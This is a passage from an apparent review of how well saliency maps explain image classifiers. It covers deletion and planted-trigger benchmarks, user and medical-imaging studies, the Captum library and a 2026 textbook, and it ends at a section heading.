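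Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they present the experiment as an illustration that these measures *can* be unreliable. They recommend that researchers use several measures and look for the reasons when the measures disagree.

### Networks trained on planted features

In a planted-feature test, the researcher builds the data so that a known feature drives the prediction, and doesn't have to infer that feature by deleting pixels. Yona and Greenfeld ran such a test with paired photographs, and in their examples the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object.

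Shah and colleagues got a worse result for the gradient with BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with two diagonals, the same for every class. In the examples they print, the gradient maps of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary perceptron highlighted both blocks, while the maps of networks trained to resist small changes to the input highlighted only the digit.

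Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage: the map for an image also marks places where the important feature appears in *other* images. A simple score shows how it can happen. Suppose the network applies the same weights $w$ to both blocks and adds up the results:

$$S = w^\top x_{\text{top}} + w^\top x_{\text{bottom}}$$

The derivative with respect to each block is $w$, so the gradient map is the same for both blocks wherever the digit is. The map shows the slopes correctly, because drawing part of a digit in the null block would change the score. It misleads only readers who take it to show what determined this prediction. Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

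Neither study explains why the plain gradient succeeded on Yona and Greenfeld's pairs, where the positions also varied. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet, which may have helped. Both sets of pictures are examples judged by eye.

A researcher who plants a feature knows that it is sufficient for the task, but can only assume that the network uses all of that feature and nothing else. In BlockMNIST, for example, the null block contains no information about the class, but it does show where the digit is not, and a network could use that information.

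### Scores on planted triggers

Casper and colleagues (2023) used planted features to test more methods. Their networks contained trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger, such as a small patch, and a particular output. When the trigger appears in an image, it determines the network's output, so a faithful map for that output should highlight the trigger.

They scored 16 methods from Captum, a software library of attribution methods. The true map was 1 at each pixel of the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and the maps under test had values between −1 and 1. Each method's score was the average absolute difference between its map and the true map, so lower was better. For comparison, they scored an edge detector and a map of all zeros.

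Most of the 16 methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but 15 of them failed to beat the blank map almost all of the time. Only the occlusion map, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, beat it consistently.

Casper himself gives two reasons to interpret these results cautiously. A map can fail to beat the blank one and still be useful, since a person may recognise the trigger from a highlighted part of it. Beating the blank map is also easy, because a map with one correctly marked pixel and zeros elsewhere would do so.

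An example with 100 pixels, five of them in the trigger, makes both points clear.

| Map | Total difference from the truth |
|---|---|
| Blank | 5 |
| One trigger pixel at 1, the rest at 0 | 4 |
| All five trigger pixels at 1, the other 95 at 0.1 | 9.5 |

The third map ranks every trigger pixel above every other pixel, and a viewer would see the trigger at once. It still scores worse than the blank map because the small values in its background add up. The score therefore favours methods whose maps are close to zero outside the trigger. Occlusion has an advantage because covering a part of the image that the network ignores hardly changes the output, whereas the gradient is rarely exactly zero anywhere.

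So the 15 methods that failed may still be able to locate a trigger, and a score based on the ranking of the pixels could give a different result. Occlusion's success is easier to interpret, since it had to find something to beat the blank map consistently. Occlusion also does what Bilodeau and colleagues advise, which is to change the input and run the network again. These results don't show whether people can identify a planted feature from a map.

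The results can also depend on whether the maps explain logits or probabilities, as in the 2024 backdoor benchmark, so a ranking of methods on triggers may hold only for the output explained.

### Leading methods in 2026

Methods that search for important regions by running the network many times have the best recent insertion scores. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method called Greedy, which divides the image into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the output. This takes about 4,100 runs of the network. Because Greedy adds one region at a time, it can miss a set of regions that matter only in combination.

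Gu and colleagues use two methods to give the greedy search a better starting point. CoPAIR tries large regions individually and in pairs. TRACE draws random sets of small regions, keeps the highest-scoring sets, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next draw. The greedy search then completes the ranking.

The table shows their results for images in their "Correct" group. CLIP RN101 is a convolutional network trained on images with captions. Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion.

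| Method | ResNet-101, insertion | ResNet-101, deletion | CLIP RN101, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.668 |
| CoPAIR, then Greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 0.704 |
| TRACE, then Greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.685 |

TRACE had the best insertion score on one network and CoPAIR on the other. Both worsened ResNet-101's deletion score. Gu and colleagues report that on CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer, the search methods far outperformed others, including the plain gradient.

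These scores partly result from the design of the main experiments, in which the search looks for regions that produce a high output when the rest of the image is hidden. The insertion test measures the same thing, and the gradient methods in the comparison did not search for such regions. A search through thousands of partly hidden images may also find combinations that raise the output because of the hidden areas themselves, and an insertion test would not detect this. The scores do establish that the chosen regions are enough to produce the network's answer when the rest of the image is hidden in the same way.

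Across the different tests, the leading method changes with the measure.

| Measure | Leading methods | Main weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ImageNet images (2026) | TRACE or CoPAIR, followed by Greedy | The methods search for what the test rewards |
| Deletion, ResNet-101 (2026) | Greedy without the new starting points | The network sees unfamiliar images |
| ROAR, ImageNet (2018) | SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad | It scores new networks and favours compact regions |
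| ROAR, CIFAR-10 (2019 and 2021) | Grad-CAM, extremal perturbations and pruning-based maps | Same as above |
| Distance from a planted trigger (2023) | Occlusion | Faint background values count heavily |

None of these measures tests whether a map explains the choice between two classes. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) criticise insertion and deletion for this reason and propose four new measures. One tests maps meant to explain why a network gave class $B$ a higher probability than class $A$. It removes between 10% and 90% of the highest-ranked pixels and records the difference between the two probabilities, $f_A - f_B$, at each step.

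Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for "husky" and 0.2 for "shih-tzu". The difference, shih-tzu minus husky, is −0.5. If a map marks the features that separate the breeds, removing them might change the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, raising the difference to 0.3. If a map marks the whole dog, removing the dog might leave 0.1 and 0.05, a difference of −0.05. An ordinary deletion test would score the second map higher because the probability of "husky" falls further, but the new measure scores the first map higher because the difference rises further.

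This could expose the class insensitivity of guided backpropagation and the alpha-beta rule, which an ordinary deletion test can miss. The new measures still black out pixels, so they also test the network on images unlike those it was trained on. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blurred and noisy replacements and found consistent trends. Tomsett and colleagues, by contrast, found that their rankings on CIFAR-10 changed with the replacement colour.

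## Studies with human users and medical experts

Deletion tests and planted features measure whether a map marks the right pixels, but a person still has to interpret the map. Researchers have therefore given people tasks, such as predicting what a network will do or deciding whether to trust it, and compared their performance with and without maps. The results vary a good deal with the task and with what the comparison group saw.

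### Predicting what a network will do

If a map helps someone understand a network, they should be better at predicting its output for a new image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. The network was a VGG-16 that recognised 20 kinds of object. Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each prediction, they could study 12 similar photographs with the network's answers: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a relevance propagation map beside each of the 12 examples, but no one saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about.

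Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. Over 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct answer, and the p-value of 0.045 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants did worst when the network was wrong, predicting 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

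The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the answers from people with maps and 54.6% from people without. People without maps more often mentioned the background, colours or picture quality. Brightness and contrast can also affect a network, but they do not belong to particular pixels, so a map may draw attention away from them.

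These maps came from the alpha-beta rule, for which Alqaraawi and colleagues report $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. This is presumably the common setting, written in the notation with a minus sign before $\beta$. Sixt and colleagues found that this setting loses most information about the class, so a different method might have helped more.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared six methods on a similar task. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept about 240 for each of three datasets, or roughly 30 for each condition. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without maps. Each participant did this three times. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps computed from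 the image alone.

The first dataset contained huskies and wolves, which the network classified by the background, such as snow or grass. The second contained leaves from two plant families that a person cannot distinguish by shape. The third contained kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 often confuses. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

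| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round with huskies and wolves, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the network's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. The network had misclassified half of the animals, so people who judged by the animal alone predicted badly. Maps that highlighted the background helped by showing them what else to consider. Coarse Grad-CAM maps worked best here, perhaps because a background fills a large area, while the plain gradient did better on leaves, where the useful detail is in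 the veins and edges.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows which part of an image influenced the network, but not which features of that part mattered. For example, a map that highlights an animal's ears does not show whether the network relied on their pointed tips or their narrow base. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This correlation rests on only three classification problems, which also differed in other ways.

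Colin and colleagues also found that deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people. Some of the least useful methods had the best scores, and they worry that focusing too much on faithfulness may reduce usefulness. But Tomsett and colleagues had shown that deletion scores can be inconsistent, so a method with a good score may not be faithful. Colin and colleagues' finding is therefore better evidence against relying on deletion scores than against aiming for faithfulness.

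### Judging whether a prediction is right

Users of a classifier may care more about knowing when it is wrong than about predicting its output. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score and asked them to accept or reject the label. One group saw only this information. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, the three most similar training images of the predicted class, or a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

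Nguyen and colleagues planned to include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
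| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made almost no difference to people's accuracy, and similar training images helped significantly more. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either extremal perturbation maps or training images than with no explanation. A heatmap often highlighted much of the dog without identifying a feature that distinguishes its breed.

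These images were unusually difficult. The network had misclassified two thirds of them, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had altered the pixels to mislead it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore calculated separate results for unaltered photographs, weighted to match the mix of easy and hard images in each dataset. For ImageNet, accepting every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those with the best heatmap were right 88.8% of the time.

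Much of this apparent benefit of four percentage points may come from the heatmap directing people's attention to the object. All three kinds of heatmap beat the automatic rule by about 6 to 8 points, including the one that highlighted the most prominent object, even though that heatmap contains no information about the classifier.

For unaltered dog photographs, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time. People with heatmaps did worse, while people with similar training images reached 82.9%. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six who used training images 76.7%, but the groups were too small to estimate the difference reliably. In an earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues, Integrated Gradients maps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs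 of faces.

#### Choosing between maps without class names

In these tasks, participants could use their own knowledge of the objects. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) prevented this in *HIVE* by hiding the class names. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class. They had to choose the map for the correct class and, in a separate question, the map for the class the network had predicted. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

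| Question | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Which class did the network predict? | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The first row supports this, since participants did little better than guessing when the network was wrong. But a map is meant to explain the network's answer, and in these cases that answer was wrong, so the second question is a fairer test of the map. On bird photographs, participants identified the network's prediction more than twice as often as they would have by chance, even when it was wrong. They could not have done this if the maps for all four classes were identical, so Grad-CAM maps do depend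 on the chosen class.

In another task, participants saw one prediction with its map and said how confident they were that it was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute the trust in incorrect predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The study shows that the maps gave people little help in spotting errors. It does not show that the maps caused the misplaced trust, because it compared the results with chance and not with a group that had no maps.

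*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the ratings in HIVE because people differ widely when they rate a vague idea with a number. This criticism concerns explanations that compare an image with typical examples. It applies less to the choice between four maps, because that choice has a right answer.

Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate, or 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

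A common shortcut for evaluating maps is to measure how well they cover the object that a person has outlined. Two of these studies also tested this shortcut and found that a map that covers the object well does not necessarily help anyone judge the label. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between this measure and people's answers, and Nguyen and colleagues found correlations with accuracy ranging from −0.12 to 0.22.

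### Finding a fault in a network

The best-known success for maps as a debugging tool is the original husky and wolf experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). They deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which wolves stood in snow and huskies did not. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier after seeing some of its predictions, and again after seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on snow, and fewer participants trusted it afterwards. Because every participant saw the explanations second, some might have become more doubtful on a second look even without them. The larger experiment by Colin and colleagues avoided this problem and also found that maps helped.

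In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of faults. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound. Each of the others had learned to rely on the background, had been trained on wrong labels, had random weights in its top layer or was tested on breeds absent from its training data.

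Testers rejected the network with wrong training labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three kinds of map. They also rejected the network with random weights and the one tested on unknown breeds. In all three cases they relied mostly on the predicted breeds, which were visibly wrong, and rarely on the maps.

The network that relied on the background was a better test of the maps, because testers might not be able to detect its fault from the predicted breeds. Most testers noticed that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, compared with 4 for the sound network. With Integrated Gradients, both networks had a median rating of 3. The first two kinds of map may therefore have helped, though some testers still recommended the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues did not include a group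 that saw no maps, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

In a larger study two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). About half had trained a machine learning model before. This time one group saw no explanations, and the researchers told some participants which spurious correlations the network might rely on. A spurious correlation is a feature, such as a text tag in the corner of an image, that goes with a class in the training data but has no real connection to it.

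Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses in advance, and a method that ranks training images by their influence. The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
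| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for finding an unknown signal. For SmoothGrad, this is true if "effective" means that people reject the network. But the maps did make people less willing to recommend it. SmoothGrad users rated the faulty network one point lower than people without explanations did, whether or not they knew about the signal.

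### Why it helps to know what to look for

The 2022 study also included experiments without participants, which help explain these results. In one, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added an "MGH" tag to every X-ray of a child before puberty, so the network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. To check whether it had, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had assigned to other groups and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty". They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched and sound if fewer than 10% did.

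When an X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps highlighted it. The structural similarity (SSIM) between these maps and an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. Someone who already suspects that the network relies on the tag can therefore check whether the "pre-puberty" map for a tagged X-ray highlights it.

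Someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. A map can mark only what is in the image, so these maps do not show the problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound networks for such X-rays and took the result as evidence that the fault stays hidden. Their figures support this less clearly, because the SSIM for the three methods other than guided backpropagation was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale. The maps of the two networks differed, but a person with only one network cannot make this comparison, and the difference does not identify the tag as the cause.

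*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether an explanation can reveal an unknown signal, and argues that some methods may do so. A person looking at a few maps may still miss a difference that such a measurement can detect.

A map can also give a false alarm by highlighting a feature the network does not rely on. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged X-rays to the sound network, which did not rely on the tag, its maps still resembled the ideal map of the tag, with SSIM values between 0.46 and 0.61. One likely reason is that printed letters have sharp edges, which many maps highlight whatever the network has learned. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best in the faulty network, but it was also the most prone to false alarms in the sound one.

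None of the four methods reliably revealed that a third network relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Blur has no outline of its own that would show up in a map.

Once someone suspects that a network relies on a particular tag, adding the tag to other images tests this more directly than a map does, and the researchers used this test to decide which networks were faulty. A map is most useful earlier, when it can lead someone to suspect the tag. The husky and wolf images suited this use because snow is easy to recognise and appeared in the images that participants examined. A hospital tag on a few X-rays among thousands is much easier to miss.

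### Highlighted words in a text classifier

Saliency also helped people with a more open-ended task involving text. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) asked people to write texts that a language classifier would get wrong, and gave them a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's decision. Starting from an existing text, people could use the highlighting to choose which words to change to bring the classifier closer to an error.

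The highlighting helped people find errors. It suits this task because the writer can test every attempt on the classifier. If the highlighting points to the wrong word, the writer loses some time but does not form a false belief about the classifier. However, the method finds only errors close to the starting text, and it took a great deal of human effort. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to scale up.

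Highlights can mislead people who cannot check them in this way. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to identify fake reviews with the help of a classifier. Highlighted words increased their trust in the classifier's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

### Comparing maps with marks on medical images

In medicine, researchers often compare a map with the region an expert has marked as abnormal. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) did this for networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It measured how much the maps overlapped with boxes drawn around the signs of disease, and how the overlap changed with random weights or shuffled labels. It also compared maps from different networks, both within and across architectures.

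A larger study from the same year, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), applied similar tests to eight methods on two datasets, one for outlining abnormalities and one for drawing boxes around them. Every method failed at least one test. Five of the eight failed the weight randomisation test on the first dataset, but only two failed it on the second, so whether a method passed depended partly on the images and the networks.

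All eight methods were also worse at locating abnormalities than networks built for that purpose, and most gave less consistent results from one trained network to another. The study recommends using a localisation network if the aim is to find the abnormality. This is sound advice, but the comparison is uneven because a localisation network learns from examples with marked locations, while a saliency map depends on what a classifier learned from labels for whole images.

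A low overlap with an expert's marks can mean that the map is inaccurate or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Conversely, *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a map that highlights the expected object looks correct even if the network relies on something else. The table shows the four possibilities for a chest X-ray that contains both signs of pneumonia and a hospital tag.

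| Network relies on | Map highlights | Agrees with the expert? | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of disease | Signs of disease | Yes | Nothing |
| Signs of disease | Tag | No | The map |
| Tag | Tag | No | The network |
| Tag | Signs of disease | Yes | Both |

A map is most useful in the third case, because it reveals a dangerous fault, yet a comparison with expert marks counts it as a failure. In the fourth case, the map gets a perfect score although it hides the fact that the network is unsafe. Agreement with experts therefore cannot measure faithfulness unless the researchers already know what the network relies on.

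*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for the two questions. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted region changes the network's prediction. It has causability if it helps a pathologist reach a medically meaningful understanding, for instance by highlighting a known pattern of cancerous glands rather than the edge of the slide. In the third case above, the map has causal validity but not causability. Innani and colleagues argue that clinical trust requires both.

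Researchers can test causal validity by occluding parts of an image, but Innani and colleagues warn that a patch of solid colour does not resemble anything in a real tissue sample and can distort the result.

None of these comparisons measures whether doctors make better diagnoses with a map. Medical experts also disagree about how much explanations matter for clinical use. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered requirements for AI systems that predict disease or response to treatment from medical data. The panel judged accurate reference data, good performance and reliable results on new patients to be essential, but only recommended explainability. Innani and colleagues give explanations somewhat more weight, especially for high-risk decisions and when a system is new.

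## Who still uses saliency maps, and who moved to other methods

Researchers who apply image classifiers, for example in medicine, still use Grad-CAM in 2026. Standard software can still run the plain gradient map, the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, but there is less evidence that people choose them. Many interpretability researchers, especially those who study language models, now try to work out a network's internal mechanisms instead of making saliency maps.

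Most of the evidence about who uses saliency maps is indirect. Reviews of new methods show what researchers are developing, software shows what programmers can run, and guidelines show what experts recommend, but none of these is a measure of how many people use the maps. A survey that sampled a whole profession could provide one. Krishna and colleagues interviewed only data scientists who already used attribution methods, so their results cannot show how common those methods are.

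### Applied vision and medicine

Grad-CAM is one of a family of methods called class activation maps, which researchers are still actively studying. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers published since 2016 that introduce, refine, evaluate or analyse these maps. It describes the family as one of the most widely used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people.

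The 57 papers do not measure that use, because Eshghi and colleagues left out application papers that merely include a Grad-CAM picture and searched only selected publishers and conferences. They searched for activation maps, so their review also cannot show whether research on the plain gradient map, the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation has declined.

The review shows a shift from early methods, which explained one class score from one coarse layer, to newer ones, which often combine several layers or compare classes. Finer-CAM, for example, explains why a network gave one class a higher score than a similar class. Other methods adapt the idea to transformers, which divide an image into patches and update each patch using information from all the others.

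Some researchers use class activation maps to train segmentation networks rather than to explain classifiers. Drawing exact outlines around the objects in thousands of training images takes a lot of work, so they use a classifier's maps as rough outlines instead. A good map for this purpose covers the whole object, even if the classifier relied on only part of it, so evidence that a map is unfaithful gives these researchers little reason to stop using it.

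Some medical papers still use Grad-CAM as an explanation. In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) trained a small convolutional network to sort retinal scans into three disease categories and a normal one. The network classified 95.03% of the test images correctly, and they examined it with several methods, including Grad-CAM. They also describe two earlier compact networks for such scans, one explained with LIME and Grad-CAM and the other with LIME and SHAP.

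The network's weakest result was on drusen, which are small deposits in the retina. About a quarter of the scans it labelled as drusen belonged to another category, mostly normal scans and scans that showed abnormal new blood vessels. An ordinary Grad-CAM map for "drusen" shows which regions raised that score, but it doesn't show why the network scored "drusen" above "normal", which a doctor would also want to know.

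Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies in computational pathology, which uses software to analyse digitised tissue samples, and concluded that researchers had mainly used explanation methods to produce pictures such as heatmaps.

Computing time partly explains which methods these researchers chose. A slide can contain billions of pixels, and layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and RISE (which covers random parts of the image many times and combines the results) often take hours per slide. According to Innani and colleagues, most research therefore relies on faster methods, such as Grad-CAM and attention overlays. An attention overlay shows how much weight the network gave to each patch of the slide.

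Saliency maps also seem to remain important to researchers. Elisha and colleagues call them "a cornerstone of visual explanation", while noting that there is no consensus about what the maps are for. This is evidence of the maps' standing in the field, not of how widely they are used, and it comes from researchers who were proposing new ways to evaluate them.

### Advice to pathologists

Innani and colleagues match each method to a question a pathologist might ask. To see where a network focused, they recommend class activation maps, Grad-CAM or attention overlays, or LIME or RISE if a vendor does not give access to the network's internals. To measure how much each part of the image contributed, they recommend layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT.

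The recommended methods do not include the plain gradient map, the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. This is consistent with experts having moved away from them, but it does not show why. Failed randomisation tests cannot explain every omission, because the plain gradient map passed them.

Innani and colleagues want researchers to change a highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes before claiming that the region drives it. They recommend occlusion maps and RISE for this, with realistic changes such as blurring the tissue, filling a gap with neighbouring tissue or varying the colour of the stain. They also ask researchers to report at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and to describe any disagreement. Agreement between such different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between similar ones, such as LIME and KernelSHAP.

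Some of the advice from Innani and colleagues has known problems. They suggest ROAR as a check on faithfulness, but ROAR scores a retrained network rather than the original. They also recommend layer-wise relevance propagation without distinguishing between its rules, and ask researchers to report which rule they used. With the usual alpha-beta settings, the maps for two diagnoses could be almost identical, and a pathologist who did not know this would learn little from the rule's name.

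Innani and colleagues consider heatmaps valuable for exploring and debugging a network but insufficient for clinical use or regulatory approval. They note that US and European regulators do not currently specify how much evidence about explanations a developer must provide. They suggest heatmaps might be enough for low-risk tasks, such as screening slides before a pathologist examines them, while high-risk tasks would require several methods and tests across different institutions. Only a few studies in the field come close to this standard, so the recommendations reflect what experts want more than current practice.

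### The Captum library

Captum, Facebook's open-source library for networks built with PyTorch, still offers all the early maps. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* covers the plain gradient map (under the name "Saliency"), the DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps. Its *API Reference* also lists layer-wise relevance propagation.

The descriptions explain how each method works but don't mention the randomisation or class-switch tests. The entry for Guided Grad-CAM gives its designers' reasoning that it combines the fine detail of guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the class, but leaves out that the fine detail hardly depends on the class. The entry for the DeconvNet links to *Salient deconvolutional networks*, in which Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that problem, but only as further reading on the method.

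The warning on Captum's *Deconvolution* page is about how the model is programmed, and Captum's source code repeats it for guided backpropagation. The library can replace the normal backward rule at the ReLUs only if the programmer has built them as separate modules. Otherwise the normal rule still applies, and a user who asked for guided backpropagation may get the plain gradient instead.

The same thing happens in a network without ReLUs, as Padmanabhan and colleagues pointed out for EfficientDet-D0. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* includes a note that the two methods make sense for models with ReLUs.

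Captum also offers two measures of a map's quality: infidelity, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues used, and sensitivity, which is how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Neither compares the maps for two classes, so a method that produced the same stable map for every class could do well on sensitivity.

A method's presence in a library is weak evidence that people use it. Captum's implementations of DeconvNet and guided backpropagation share nearly all their code and differ in a single setting, so keeping both takes little work. Removing either could break existing programs.

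### A textbook from 2026

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) has a chapter on understanding convolutional networks and teaches two kinds of saliency map, the plain gradient map and Grad-CAM. It presents Grad-CAM as a coarser but less noisy alternative, and does not cover the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation.

The chapter tests both maps on a planted feature but does not include a randomisation test. One network is trained to tell cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10 photographs. A second network is trained on the same task after the experimenter adds a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every automobile photograph in the training set.

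The second network came to rely on the marker. It classified 98.0% of test images correctly with the marker but only 63.0% without it, while the first network scored 83.5% with it and 86.5% without it. The table shows how often the brightest point of each map fell inside the marker's corner, which covers about 2% of the image.

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
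| Trained without the marker | With marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | With marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Without marker | 56% | 92% |

When the marker was present, both maps revealed the shortcut almost every time. The last row is harder to interpret. Birchfield takes it as evidence that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is absent, because it highlights the place where the network has learned to detect one.

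Whether this counts as success depends on what the user wants to know. Adding a white square to the corner would change the score, so a gradient map should highlight the corner even when it contains nothing unusual. But this could mislead a user who wants to know which visible features produced the prediction, as with the null blocks in BlockMNIST. The network might also treat the missing square as evidence for "cat", in which case the corner did influence the prediction.

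As with the hand X-rays, the experimenter did not need a map to find the fault, because testing the network with and without the marker had already exposed it. Birchfield argues that accuracy alone cannot reveal a shortcut, which is true if every test image contains the same shortcut as the training images.

In one of the exercises, students compute the gradient of the probability instead of the logit and compare the two maps. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that this choice could change a map without changing any prediction.

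The textbook is limited evidence about teaching in general. Birchfield has taught computer vision at the University of Washington for seven years, but he explains in the preface that the language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the text from course notes that were also AI-written. The choice of maps may therefore reflect what is common in online teaching material as much as his own judgement.

The next table shows which of the early maps the library, the textbook and the pathology recommendations include.

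| Method | Available in Captum | Taught by Birchfield | Recommended by Innani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeconvNet | Yes | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | No | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes | To locate important regions |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | No | To measure contributions |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | No | To measure contributions |
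| Occlusion maps | Yes | No | To test whether a region affects the prediction |

### The move to internal mechanisms

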